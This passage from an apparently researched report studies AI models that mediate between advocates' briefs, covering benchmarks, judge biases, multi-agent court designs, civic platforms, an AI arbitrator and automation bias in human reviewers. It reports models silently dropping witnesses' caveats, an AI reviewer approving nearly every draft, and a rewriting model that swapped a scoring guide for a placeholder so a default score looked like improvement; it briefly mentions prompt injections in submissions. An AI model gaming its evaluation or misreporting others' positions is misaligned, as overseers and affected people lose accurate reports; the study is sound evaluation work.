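To test whether the models met their duty to verify, Xie and colleagues had them act as judges in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers changed one procedural fact in one side's arguments, usually the lower court's decision, and left the case record correct. The models repeated the false fact as true in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%.

This error was easy to avoid. The task instructions told the models to begin by stating what the lower court had held, so they had a reason to look up the fact that was usually wrong. They may also have remembered the cases from their training. An invented customer forecast for a market that doesn't exist yet would be much harder to catch, because no official record would contradict it.

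Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning the false one. Without a reminder of their duties, the models named and rejected the error in only 9% of rulings. For the Supreme Court case, a silent correction may be good enough. But a city that uses the same advocates repeatedly would want to know about the error so it could treat that advocate's other claims more cautiously.

The models failed in their duty to relay much more often. UK parliamentary committees collect written evidence for their inquiries and publish reports that cite it. For 120 inquiries, Xie and colleagues chose one claim from each of two witnesses on opposing sides and rewrote each claim to include two limitations, such as a small sample and a restriction to one region. Each model then wrote the committee's report.

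The models cited 877 claims and dropped both limitations from 410 of them, or 47%. A claim that kept one of its two limitations counted as a success, so this figure understates the loss. The models also left out more than half of the claims. Some omissions are inevitable in a report on a large inquiry, but a missing condition can reverse a principal's position. The families who accept a clubroom that is staffed and open until six, for example, might reject an unstaffed one that closes at four.

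### Telling the model its duties

Xie and colleagues repeated every test with a short list of duties added to the instructions. The area chair, for example, had to judge arguments by the quality of their evidence rather than by counting votes. The added duties reduced majority-following from 48% to 28% and the loss of both limitations from 47% to 33%, but the effect varied greatly between models.

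| Model | Against ICLR, paper only | Followed generic majority | Same, with duties | Dropped both limitations | Same, with duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 51% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 47% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% | 50% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% | 71% | 33% | 57% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29% | 43% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
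| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42% | 66% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21% | 38% | 29% | 48% | 29% |
| All eight | 31% | 48% | 28% | 47% | 33% |

Claude Opus 5 went against ICLR equally often with and without the generic majority, so on average the reviews had no effect on it. GLM-5.3 went against ICLR 46 percentage points more often with the majority, based on the rounded figures in the table. A city can't infer this behaviour from a model's general ability, since GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but had the lowest overall role-integrity score when the models weren't given the list of duties.

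The list also made the models more likely to reject well-supported majorities. In the control version, where the majority wrote the specific reviews, the models' agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 99% to 84%. Telling a mediating model to resist majorities may therefore protect a neglected minority in some cases but obstruct a sensible consensus in others.

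The models also cited more of the witnesses' claims when the duties were listed, which could have changed the results by changing which claims counted. But the improvement remained for the 723 claims that a model cited both with and without the list. With the list, the models restored limitations to 139 of these claims and newly dropped them from 51, so the share of claims that lost their limitations fell from 46% to 33%.

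None of the committee chair's listed duties required it to repeat the limitations a witness stated. The closest duty was to separate uncertain and contested evidence from established findings. An instruction to repeat every claim with all its conditions might work better, and a city could test one cheaply.

### Adding a second AI reviewer

One way to catch a mediating model's mistakes is to have another model review its draft. In RI-Bench, the program chair could do this because it received the paper and the reviews as well as the area chair's recommendation. Without the list of duties, it agreed with the recommendation in 933 of 944 adversarial cases.

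Even if all 11 disagreements had moved a paper's decision away from the generic majority's, the second tier would have reduced the rate of majority-following only from 49.6% to 48.4%. When the list of duties told the program chair to override any recommendation that merely tallied votes, the chair disagreed in 48 of 939 cases, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accounted for 28 of them.

The program chair had the same files as the area chair and may have reached the same conclusion independently, so this much agreement doesn't prove that it approved recommendations without assessing them. Even so, if a city adds three AI reviewers and reports that all three approved the draft, the second and third approvals may add no information to the first.

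Letting the second model see the first one's conclusion may also reduce its independence. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong answers from peers caused a panel of AI safety reviewers to flag every harmless item as harmful. It might be better for the second model to write its own recommendation from the briefs before it sees the first model's. The head of planning could then examine the points where the two recommendations differ. RI-Bench does not test this arrangement.

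### Fixed submissions and disputed labels

The witnesses in RI-Bench couldn't complain when a report dropped their caveats. A live advocate could compare the draft with its brief and object, as the school families do in the city's example. Such objections might restore many of the lost caveats, but they might also put more pressure on the mediating model to agree with whoever objects most persistently. The benchmark doesn't measure either effect, because every run ends with the first decision, ruling or report.

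RI-Bench also doesn't test a model doing the same work outside a hierarchy. A single model that interviewed the witnesses itself might drop just as many of their caveats. The 47% figure is therefore evidence of a weakness that a hybrid design has to address, but not that a single-model baseline would do better. Each parliamentary inquiry also included up to 400,000 characters of material, and a model may preserve conditions more easily in three short briefs.

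The figure also depends on what counts as dropping a limitation. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled most of the court and parliamentary results, and three people checked a sample. With the original and duty-list runs combined, the loss rate is 39% by the machine labels. Applying each person's judgements to the full results gives 14%, 46% and 83%, and applying their majority view gives 43%. The list of duties reduced the loss by 14 points according to the machine labels, by 8 points according to the majority view, and not at all according to one person's labels.

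More precise questions might reduce this disagreement. In a pilot, Xie and colleagues asked two new annotators whether a report restated the finding and whether it kept each limitation, then derived the label from those answers. The annotators agreed on 9 of 12 claims. Twelve claims are too few to show an improvement, but a city auditing its drafts would also do better to ask about each condition than whether the draft was fair overall.

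### Order, length and formatting

Xie and colleagues' reviews were similar in length, and the models could open the files in any order. Real advocates will submit briefs of different lengths and layouts, and a mediating model has to read one of them first. Researchers have studied the effects of length, layout and order mainly in "model judges", language models that choose the better of two answers. Choosing between two answers is simpler than drafting a recommendation from several briefs, so the results are a better guide to which effects to test for than to how large they will be.

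*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. Each model saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the study measured how far the first position's win rate was from 0.5. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A value of 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but some other recent models did worse, including GPT-5.4 at 0.083.

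A model can have an order bias and still look dependable. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, yet both had order biases above 0.10. A city that tests its mediating model by running the same briefs twice in the same order will therefore miss this bias.

Studies disagree on whether models favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between an answer's length and its chance of winning, with correlations below 0.011 for every model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found large effects in three of five models. It used pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to 1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o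 scored close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies and appears to have no length bias in one and a strong length bias in the other, probably because the studies used different kinds of answer pairs. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in quality, so a judge can compare them on more than length, whereas answers in padded pairs differ in little else. Length may therefore matter most when two advocates have about equally good cases. This would fit the budget simulations by Anthis and colleagues, in which longer messages gained influence.

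The largest bias Soumik found was about formatting. When content was the same, four of the five models strongly preferred text with headings, bold type and lists to plain prose, scoring from 0.40 to 0.76 on the same kind of scale. GPT-4o scored only 0.10. The preference goes beyond readability, since two people judging a sample of the same pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may differ. A city can avoid the problem by giving every advocate the same template.

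Removing order effects takes more computation, because the usual method is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik combined this with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning, and agreement with human judgments rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7.3 points, so reversing the order didn't produce the whole improvement.

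Recording a tie whenever the order changes the verdict also discards information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four older families of openly available models, and 55.4% of the verdicts changed when the order did. Treating all of these as ties would remove the order bias, but also any real preference the judge had. With three briefs, the city could run the mediating model in all six orders. If the recommendation changes, the head of planning should know that the order of the briefs affected it.

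Submissions can also contain text meant to steer the mediating model, as in the prompt injections that Gudiño-Rosero studied.

### Favouring text from the same model family

A mediating model may also favour briefs written by models from its own family. This is difficult to measure because a judge might favour its own family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. For example, the Yi judge gave answers from another Yi model 49.7% support, while judges from the other three families gave them only 42.1%. The Yi judge had thus raised a weak competitor's score by 7.6 points, although its rating looks impartial on its own.

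Judges from all four families favoured their own family's text, by an average of 6.7 points (range 3.4 to 8.4). Familiarity may partly explain this. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this statistical association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Other studies found a less uniform pattern. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) separated favouritism toward a model's own answers from favouritism toward its family. GPT and Claude judges tended to give other models in their family higher scores, even after the study adjusted for quality. Some older Claude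 models showed almost no bias toward their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers unusually harshly.

Because of these differences, a city has to measure the bias in the particular models it plans to use. If one group's advocate belongs to the mediating model's family and the others don't, that group may get a small, undeserved advantage. The city could give every group the same advocate model, or have another model rewrite all the briefs in one style, but rewriting would add another stage at which caveats could disappear.

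A panel of several mediating models doesn't automatically solve the problem. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four model families. Whoever chooses the panel can therefore influence its decisions without changing any brief.

### Separating fact-finding, advocacy and verdict

Some designers split the mediating model's work among several agents, often using a court as their example. The simplest version adds two opposed advocates. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) had one agent argue for "yes" on a yes-or-no question, another argue for "no", and a third act as judge. They compared this with one call to the same model, GPT-5-mini, on 1,250 questions, most of them legal.

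The courtroom version used four calls but was about as accurate overall as the single model. However, the multi-agent designs tested gave a different answer from the single model on roughly 7.5% to 10% of the questions. When the courtroom version disagreed with the single model, it was right 47% of the time. One question asked whether a privacy policy that allowed the collection of "geolocation data" covered location data from WiFi. The single model answered no because the clause didn't mention WiFi, while the courtroom version considered what the clause was meant to cover and answered correctly.

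The courtroom version corrected about as many errors as it introduced, so its advocates didn't improve the average answer. A city could still run both designs and ask a person to examine the cases where they differ. For questions with one correct answer, at least one design would be wrong in each of those cases, but the person wouldn't see the cases where both gave the same wrong answer.

Other designs have one group of agents establish the facts before another reaches a verdict. In *JusticeAxis* (2026), a coordinating agent divides a criminal charge into its legally required elements, such as the act and the intent. A separate agent investigates each element and may assert only what its sources support. It must mark the element as found or unestablished, and the judge can't apply the law until every element is marked. In the city's case, the same rule could require the mediating model to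 mark the traders' forecast as confirmed or unconfirmed before recommending the market.

*SAMVAD* (2025), a simulation of Indian courts, separates neutral instructions from the decision. Agents for the prosecution and defence argue the case, a judge agent explains the relevant law, and other agents discuss the case in rounds and decide. In *VERDICT* (2026), a clerk agent extracts the facts, a judge agent drafts a decision, and a supervisor agent sends back drafts it flags as inaccurate, before a presiding judge agent concludes the case. The supervisor has much the same job as RI-Bench's program chair, which rarely disagreed with anything, so its role alone does not show that it is useful. Planting errors in drafts and measuring how often the supervisor catches them would test this.

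*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system that assigns part of the verdict to a conventional program instead of a language model. A prosecution agent and a defence agent each extract facts from a case and link them to passages in the text. The system translates the relevant laws into formal conditions, and the program, a solver that checks logical constraints, determines which laws apply. If the agents' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the system goes back to the text. Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard was less affected by manipulative framing and irrelevant personal details, and better at distinguishing similar laws.

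A solver's answers are only as reliable as the facts and formal rules it receives, and language models help to produce both. It can also answer only questions that rules can settle. For the vacant site, it could check whether each plan meets the budget and the planning code, but it could not determine how much evening noise residents should have to accept.

### Checks that a model cannot override

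*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that improving a model judge's instructions eventually stops helping. It describes several months of running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites instructions and another scores the results. Six rounds of rewriting one judge's scoring guide brought little lasting improvement. The only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

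In one early case, the rewriting model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The surrounding software could then no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 every time. Because the human scores were mostly near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

Wahi's solution is to have the judge only advise. Simple mechanical rules check each change first, and no model can approve a change that a rule rejects. This evidence comes from one person's account of his own systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases. Models also produced most of the human-like scores used to calibrate that particular judge. But the principle doesn't depend on the exact figures, and applying it would have stopped the impossible medicine allocations in the triage debate.

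Applying the principle to caveats takes some preparation. Xie and colleagues first tried to label the court rulings by searching for set phrases, but the results matched the human majority on only three of 84 sampled rulings. Searching a free-text draft for the families' conditions would probably do badly too, because the draft can express or contradict them in many ways. The city could instead have each advocate enter its conditions in numbered fields and require the mediating model to mark each one as met, rejected or unresolved, with a reason. A program can then block any draft that leaves a field blank.

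The mediating model could still mark a condition as met when it isn't. To measure how often this happens, the city could borrow the methods of Xie and Chen and their colleagues and alter some briefs before a trial run. The model isn't using the brief properly if removing the requirement for paid staff doesn't change what the draft says about the clubroom, or if merely rewording the requirement changes the draft's substance.

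## Field observations of platforms and pilot schemes

In a trial with altered briefs, the researcher controls all the system's inputs, but users of a public platform decide what to tell their agents, whether to read what the agents write and whether to come back. HABERMOLT has been open to the public long enough to provide some evidence of these choices. When Low and colleagues analysed it in May 2026, its 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

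The platform has advocates that their principals can correct. It uses a voting rule instead of a mediating model, and no official receives the result.

### From a chat to a winning statement

An agent builds its memory of the user through casual conversation, asking one question at a time. The user sets a "heartbeat", a schedule on which the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it seems to know enough about the user. In each one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences and ranks the statements competing to become the group's position. If an important position seems to be missing, it can add its own statement. Users can also send an agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them about that topic before joining. Some people connect an agent they run themselves using separate software called OpenClaw.

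An opinion presents one user's view. The agent reads all the opinions before it writes a statement, which proposes a position for everyone. It is instructed to look for common ground.

The Schulze method picks a winner even if the rankings form a cycle. For example, 100 agents might rank statements for the city's three plans, with A beating B 70 to 30, B beating C 75 to 25, and C beating A 55 to 45.

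The Schulze method resolves the cycle by comparing chains of victories, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. C's direct victory over A has a strength of 55. A has no direct victory over C, but it beats B with 70 votes and B beats C with 75, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 70 and A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct victory has a strength of 70 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 55. Statement A therefore wins. A statement that beats each of the others head to head wins without any need for chains.

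The method needs a complete ranking from every agent, so the platform places each new statement at the median position in every existing ranking and then recalculates the winner. Agents can move the statement up or down at a later heartbeat. The initial placement can decide the result, although Low and colleagues call the median an unbiased starting position. In the example, a new statement D would enter every ranking in second place, behind A for 45 agents, B for 30 and C for 25. It would beat A by 55 to 45, B by 70 to 30 and C by 75 to 25, and so win before any of the 100 agents had assessed it. This is less likely in a larger pool of statements, because D would lose to any statement that most agents place in their top half.

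The agents may rarely correct such placements. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which they count among the signs that revision is rare. If the agents never returned to their rankings, late statements stayed in the middle.

The platform sets no end date, so recounts can continue indefinitely unless the person who started the deliberation closes it. An official who wanted to act on the result would have to choose a cut-off date, and that choice could determine which statement she received.

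### Opinions written while the user is away

Agents that write without consulting their users make the platform practical for busy people, but when they lack information about a user, they may fall back on opinions the underlying model tends to produce. If so, the opinions they write for different users should be similar. Low and colleagues measured how close the texts were in meaning using cosine similarity, where a score of 1 means no difference.

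Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what the researchers considered a substantial memory of the user, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

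Agents that users ran themselves did no better, at 0.747, even though they probably used a wider range of models. More information about the user didn't help either. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's (correlation 0.15), though Low and colleagues note that people with long profiles may be more alike to begin with.

The interview result comes from only 33 opinions, compared with 766 that agents wrote on their own. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't fully explain the gap, but they didn't assign users to the two routes at random. Someone who picks a topic and is interviewed about it probably has more distinctive views on it than someone whose agent joined on a schedule. The agents' opinions were also alike in form because their instructions required a clear claim in the first sentence and banned phrases such as "on the other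 hand".

Agents' similar opinions can be accurate if their users really agree, which the platform could check by polling a random sample of users. If 36 agents are instead repeating one model's default view, that view gets 36 votes.

### Representative or actionable

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement, using 10 of the platform's deliberations. In three of them, a single model read all the opinions and wrote the statement, as a mediating model would. Two used the rankings from the live platform, one with the Schulze method and the other with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each statement's strength from its head-to-head results. In two more, a model wrote 15 candidate statements for the agents to rank. The last three started from a pool in which each agent had based its statement on its own user's opinion, and differed in how they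 chose the winner.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results. To measure representativeness, a judge read each agent's memory and opinion and decided whether the method's statement or a standard one suited that agent better. The standard statement came from a single model with basic instructions, and this baseline scores 0.50 by definition. The researchers ran each comparison with the statements in both orders and discarded it if the verdict changed.

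The actionability scale runs from 1 to 5. A statement of pure principle scores 1, and a general direction without specifics scores 2. To score 4, a statement must name who will act, what they will do and at least one binding detail, such as a deadline. A statement that scores 5 reads like finished legislation.

| Method | Representativeness, GPT judge | Representativeness, Claude judge | Actionability, GPT judge | Actionability, Claude judge |
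|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, basic instructions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single model, told to find a strongly held position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Live rankings, Schulze | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Live rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Model writes varied candidates, agents rank | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
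| Model writes strong candidates, agents rank | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents' own positions, agents rank | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Agents' own positions, most acceptable of top three | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents' own positions, most disagreeable | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges found the Schulze winners the most representative, but not very actionable. For the vacant site, such a statement might be that the land should serve the whole neighbourhood. "The city will open a market there by June that closes at six" would score much higher on actionability, but it gives the residents, the traders and the families something specific to reject. Low and colleagues conclude that no method can maximise both qualities, so designers have to choose a balance.

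The two judges disagree about how much representativeness a statement loses when it is made specific. When the single model was told to be specific, its statement scored 0.26 for representativeness with the GPT judge and 0.87 with the Claude judge. Moving from the Schulze winner to this statement loses more than half of the representativeness by the GPT judge's scores, but by the Claude judge's scores it loses almost none and nearly doubles actionability. The average of about 0.57 is far from either judge's score. The conclusion that agents don't recognise this statement as their own therefore depends on the GPT judge.

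Users could have settled the disagreement by rating the statements, but none did. Both judges relied on the agents' memories and opinions, so they would also have rewarded a bland statement for matching bland opinions.

The comparison offers some evidence on whether a voting rule or a mediating model works better, since both worked from advocates' opinions. The Schulze winners beat the standard single-model statements, but they came from weeks of writing and ranking, while the single model wrote one draft. Voting alone doesn't explain the advantage, because when a model wrote the candidates and the agents ranked them, the winner did worse than the standard statement. The choice between Schulze and Bradley–Terry also made little difference.

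Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the Schulze winner to make it more specific. This would put a mediating model after the vote and add details that no agent had voted on. The agents would need to vote again on the new text, and the researchers haven't tested whether the agents would still support it.

### Few users correct their agents

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The figure doesn't show how many of the others read their opinions and agreed with them, never looked, or left the platform. Experiments with human reviewers have found that even people who do look can miss mistakes.

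When users did object, they often wanted a weaker claim. One changed the description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and another inserted "generally" and an exception for national security. The platform's instructions may have caused part of this problem, because they required agents to state one clear position and not to present both sides. An agent with a cautious user therefore had little room to express that caution. Other users wanted their agent to acknowledge a second option, and one couldn't understand the agent's expert prose.

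Asking an agent to rewrite its opinion didn't always work. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Users abandoned 3 of the 12 exchanges in which they criticised an opinion. They saved 9 new versions from the others, adding substantial text of their own to 2. About half of the criticisms followed an email that pointed users to their agents' riskiest actions, so these exchanges are weak evidence of how often people would object without a reminder.

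A saved correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects only future opinions. If an agent has made the same mistake in 20 deliberations, the user has to find and fix each one. A late correction therefore requires more work when the agent does more for its user. Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate items and recording which opinions each item influenced, so that a single correction could apply to all those opinions.

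The platform also can't distinguish a user who is fixing an error from one who has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. A city would need to know which it was, because a correction means the advocate was inaccurate, while a change of mind may mean the deliberation persuaded the user.

### The AI arbitrator

HABERMOLT does not show what happens when someone must sign a binding result. This can be tested in arbitration, where two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The decision is called an award. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced an AI tool for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses.

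The American Arbitration Association's scheme for AI-led arbitration has a neutral model and human checkpoints, but no AI advocates. The parties or their lawyers write the submissions. According to the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AI arbitrator summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The model later drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final version.

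The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a product page, describes how a human arbitrator first edits the model's summaries of the key issues and then comments on its analysis of them. The arbitrator can therefore correct the reasoning before it leads to a proposed result. However, the rules let the model select the arbitrator from the association's roster, so it picks the person who will check its work. If a party objects to the arbitrator, for example because of bias, the association removes that person and the model picks another.

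The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award. In the city's case, the school families could correct a summary that recorded them as accepting an unstaffed clubroom, but not the same mistake if it first appeared in the draft. Once the award is issued, the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

Under the American Arbitration Association's rules for its AI arbitrator, the model makes a "preliminary decision", but according to the product page, a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that every award "remains the human arbitrator's award" and that the arbitrator is responsible for finding the model's mistakes. The rules also exclude the arbitrator's liability, so the legal effect of that responsibility is a separate question. Figures on how often arbitrators change a draft's outcome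 would make it easier to judge whether they decide in practice, but the product page gives none.

There may have been few drafts to change. *The surprising case for AI judges* reported that the AI arbitrator had one case on its docket in February 2026. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had issued no award by March, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later in the year, but in June its product page still described a service for two-party construction cases.

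On the same product page, the association claims that the tool resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%, and describes these figures as early results. It had already published the same time saving, and cost savings of "35% or greater", on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". Those original figures therefore can't come from live cases handled by the launched service, and by March there was still no award to confirm them.

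In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association made the larger claim that case time could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40–50%. But much of the time depends on the parties, and faster drafting can't save much if their lawyers file on the last permitted day. If the parties use all the time the February rules allow them, a case without a counterclaim takes about nine weeks, not counting the stage in which they comment on the summaries.

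Lawyers have already begun adapting to the model. *Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, advises clients to write with "AI readability in mind", using clear headings and concise statements. It also suggests a trial run on the association's Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI reasoning to predict a result from one side's submission. The formatting advice may be good for clients, since some model judges strongly prefer formatted text. The trial runs may reward the party that can afford more of them, whatever the merits of its case.

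### Deliberation.io in Washington, DC

Washington, DC, used AI at an earlier stage, to collect opinions before officials decided anything. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025) said the city would be the first in the United States to use Deliberation.io, a platform from research groups at MIT and Stanford. The pilot began in July 2025 with feedback on a public listening session about AI.

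StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* describes how participants answer a policy question, read and vote on other people's comments, and respond to follow-up questions, all anonymously. They speak for themselves, without AI advocates. An algorithm selects comments to show a range of views instead of only the most popular or extreme ones.

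The platform's AI can also question users about their reasoning in a Socratic dialogue, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists a tool for "policy synthesis" among the modules that organisers can combine. If Washington used that tool to draft policy from the comments, the pilot had something like a mediating model. If it used only the comment selection, the AI influenced what people read, but officials still had to reconcile participants' views.

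The platform gathers comments and votes but decides nothing, so nobody signs off on a result. The city's technology office runs the consultation, and officials may use or ignore what they learn. They also shape the answers by choosing the question, which in this pilot was "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" A resident who wanted the city to restrict AI would first have to reject the premise that the issue was how much to support it.

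The technology office promised to analyse the data and share a report at the end of the pilot. About four months after the launch, it was still collecting feedback and had set no end date. The city's chief technology officer, Stephen Miller, told StateScoop that the platform had improved civic engagement and that his office might use it for topics such as local budgets. Miller's office runs the project, and his assessment came without participation figures. Online consultations often attract very few people, as Madrid found, so participant numbers would be among the most useful facts to publish.

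A research director at the MIT group said that most participants were residents and employees from all eight of the city's wards. The platform doesn't verify where people live, and Miller considers this an advantage because the city also wants to hear from commuters. But coverage of every ward is weak evidence that the participants resemble the population, since eight people could be enough to cover all eight wards.

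### Volunteers and missing control groups

Users of all three systems chose to take part, which limits what a city can learn from the results. People who create an AI agent on HABERMOLT probably trust AI more than most people do, so they may check its work less. They may also be unusually interested in online debate and check it more. Residents next to a vacant site have a stronger reason to read their advocate's brief than someone whose agent has joined a discussion about AI governance. The figure of 8 users out of 91 suggests that a correction button may go unused, but a city can't use it to predict how many residents would use one.

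In arbitration, self-selection could make the AI appear to save time even if it had no effect. Suppose ordinary cases take 70 days on average, but cases between cooperative parties take 55 with or without AI. If only cooperative parties agree to use the tool, its cases will take 21% less time than the average. To measure the real effect, the association could recruit pairs of parties who agree to either procedure and assign each case at random to an arbitrator who receives the AI draft or one who doesn't. It could then compare time and cost, and have reviewers judge the quality of the awards without knowing which procedure produced them.

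Washington would need a random sample to learn what its residents think, and a comparable group answering an ordinary survey to learn whether the platform changes anyone's views. HABERMOLT could run the easiest experiment of the three by randomly choosing which agents must interview their users before joining a deliberation. If the interviewed group's opinions were still more varied, users' choice to be interviewed could not explain the difference.

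## Experiments on the human reviewer at the checkpoint

The head of planning may approve a draft because she has checked it and agrees, or because it looks finished and eleven more are waiting. Approval figures can't show which happened, so researchers need cases where they already know what the AI got wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. The head of planning would make this error if she approved the market because of a false customer forecast. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. If the draft leaves out the school families' demand for paid staff in the clubroom, nothing in the text will alert her to the omission.

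Psychologists studied these errors long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced both lax monitoring and unverified acceptance to the way people divide their attention. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of oversight helps to justify the use of faulty algorithms.

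However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted four studies that found no automation bias, against nine that did. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The head of planning is an expert with a stake in the result, so she may do better than the typical participant. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so few test someone in her position.

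### How many errors reviewers catch

In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on their own. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale, which produced 26 usable planted errors.

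The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. Conditions favoured them, because they had watched each video, already formed their own opinion, and knew that the AI could be wrong. The researchers also kept only errors that someone could verify from the video. A missing condition in a planning draft would be harder to spot, especially for someone who hadn't read the brief.

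Suppose the head of planning reviews 240 drafts a month, 24 of them contain a serious error, and she performs as these experts did. She would catch about 11 errors and miss 13. She would also object to about 22 of the 216 sound drafts. Two thirds of her objections would be mistaken, so the city would need a way to resolve them other than adopting her version.

The AI also flagged problems that the experts had missed. For example, all 12 experts accepted a video's explanation that placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. On the scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. The true gain may be smaller, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's commentary, and no comparison group scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's assessment.

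Wrong advice changed people's minds less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical experiment. Medical experts made 560 AI-supported assessments of tissue samples, judging whether a measured percentage was above or below 25%. They switched sides to follow the AI in only 67 of them, correcting a mistake 29 times and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times. The paper therefore reports an automation bias of about 7%, a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Among the switches alone, 57% made the result worse. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

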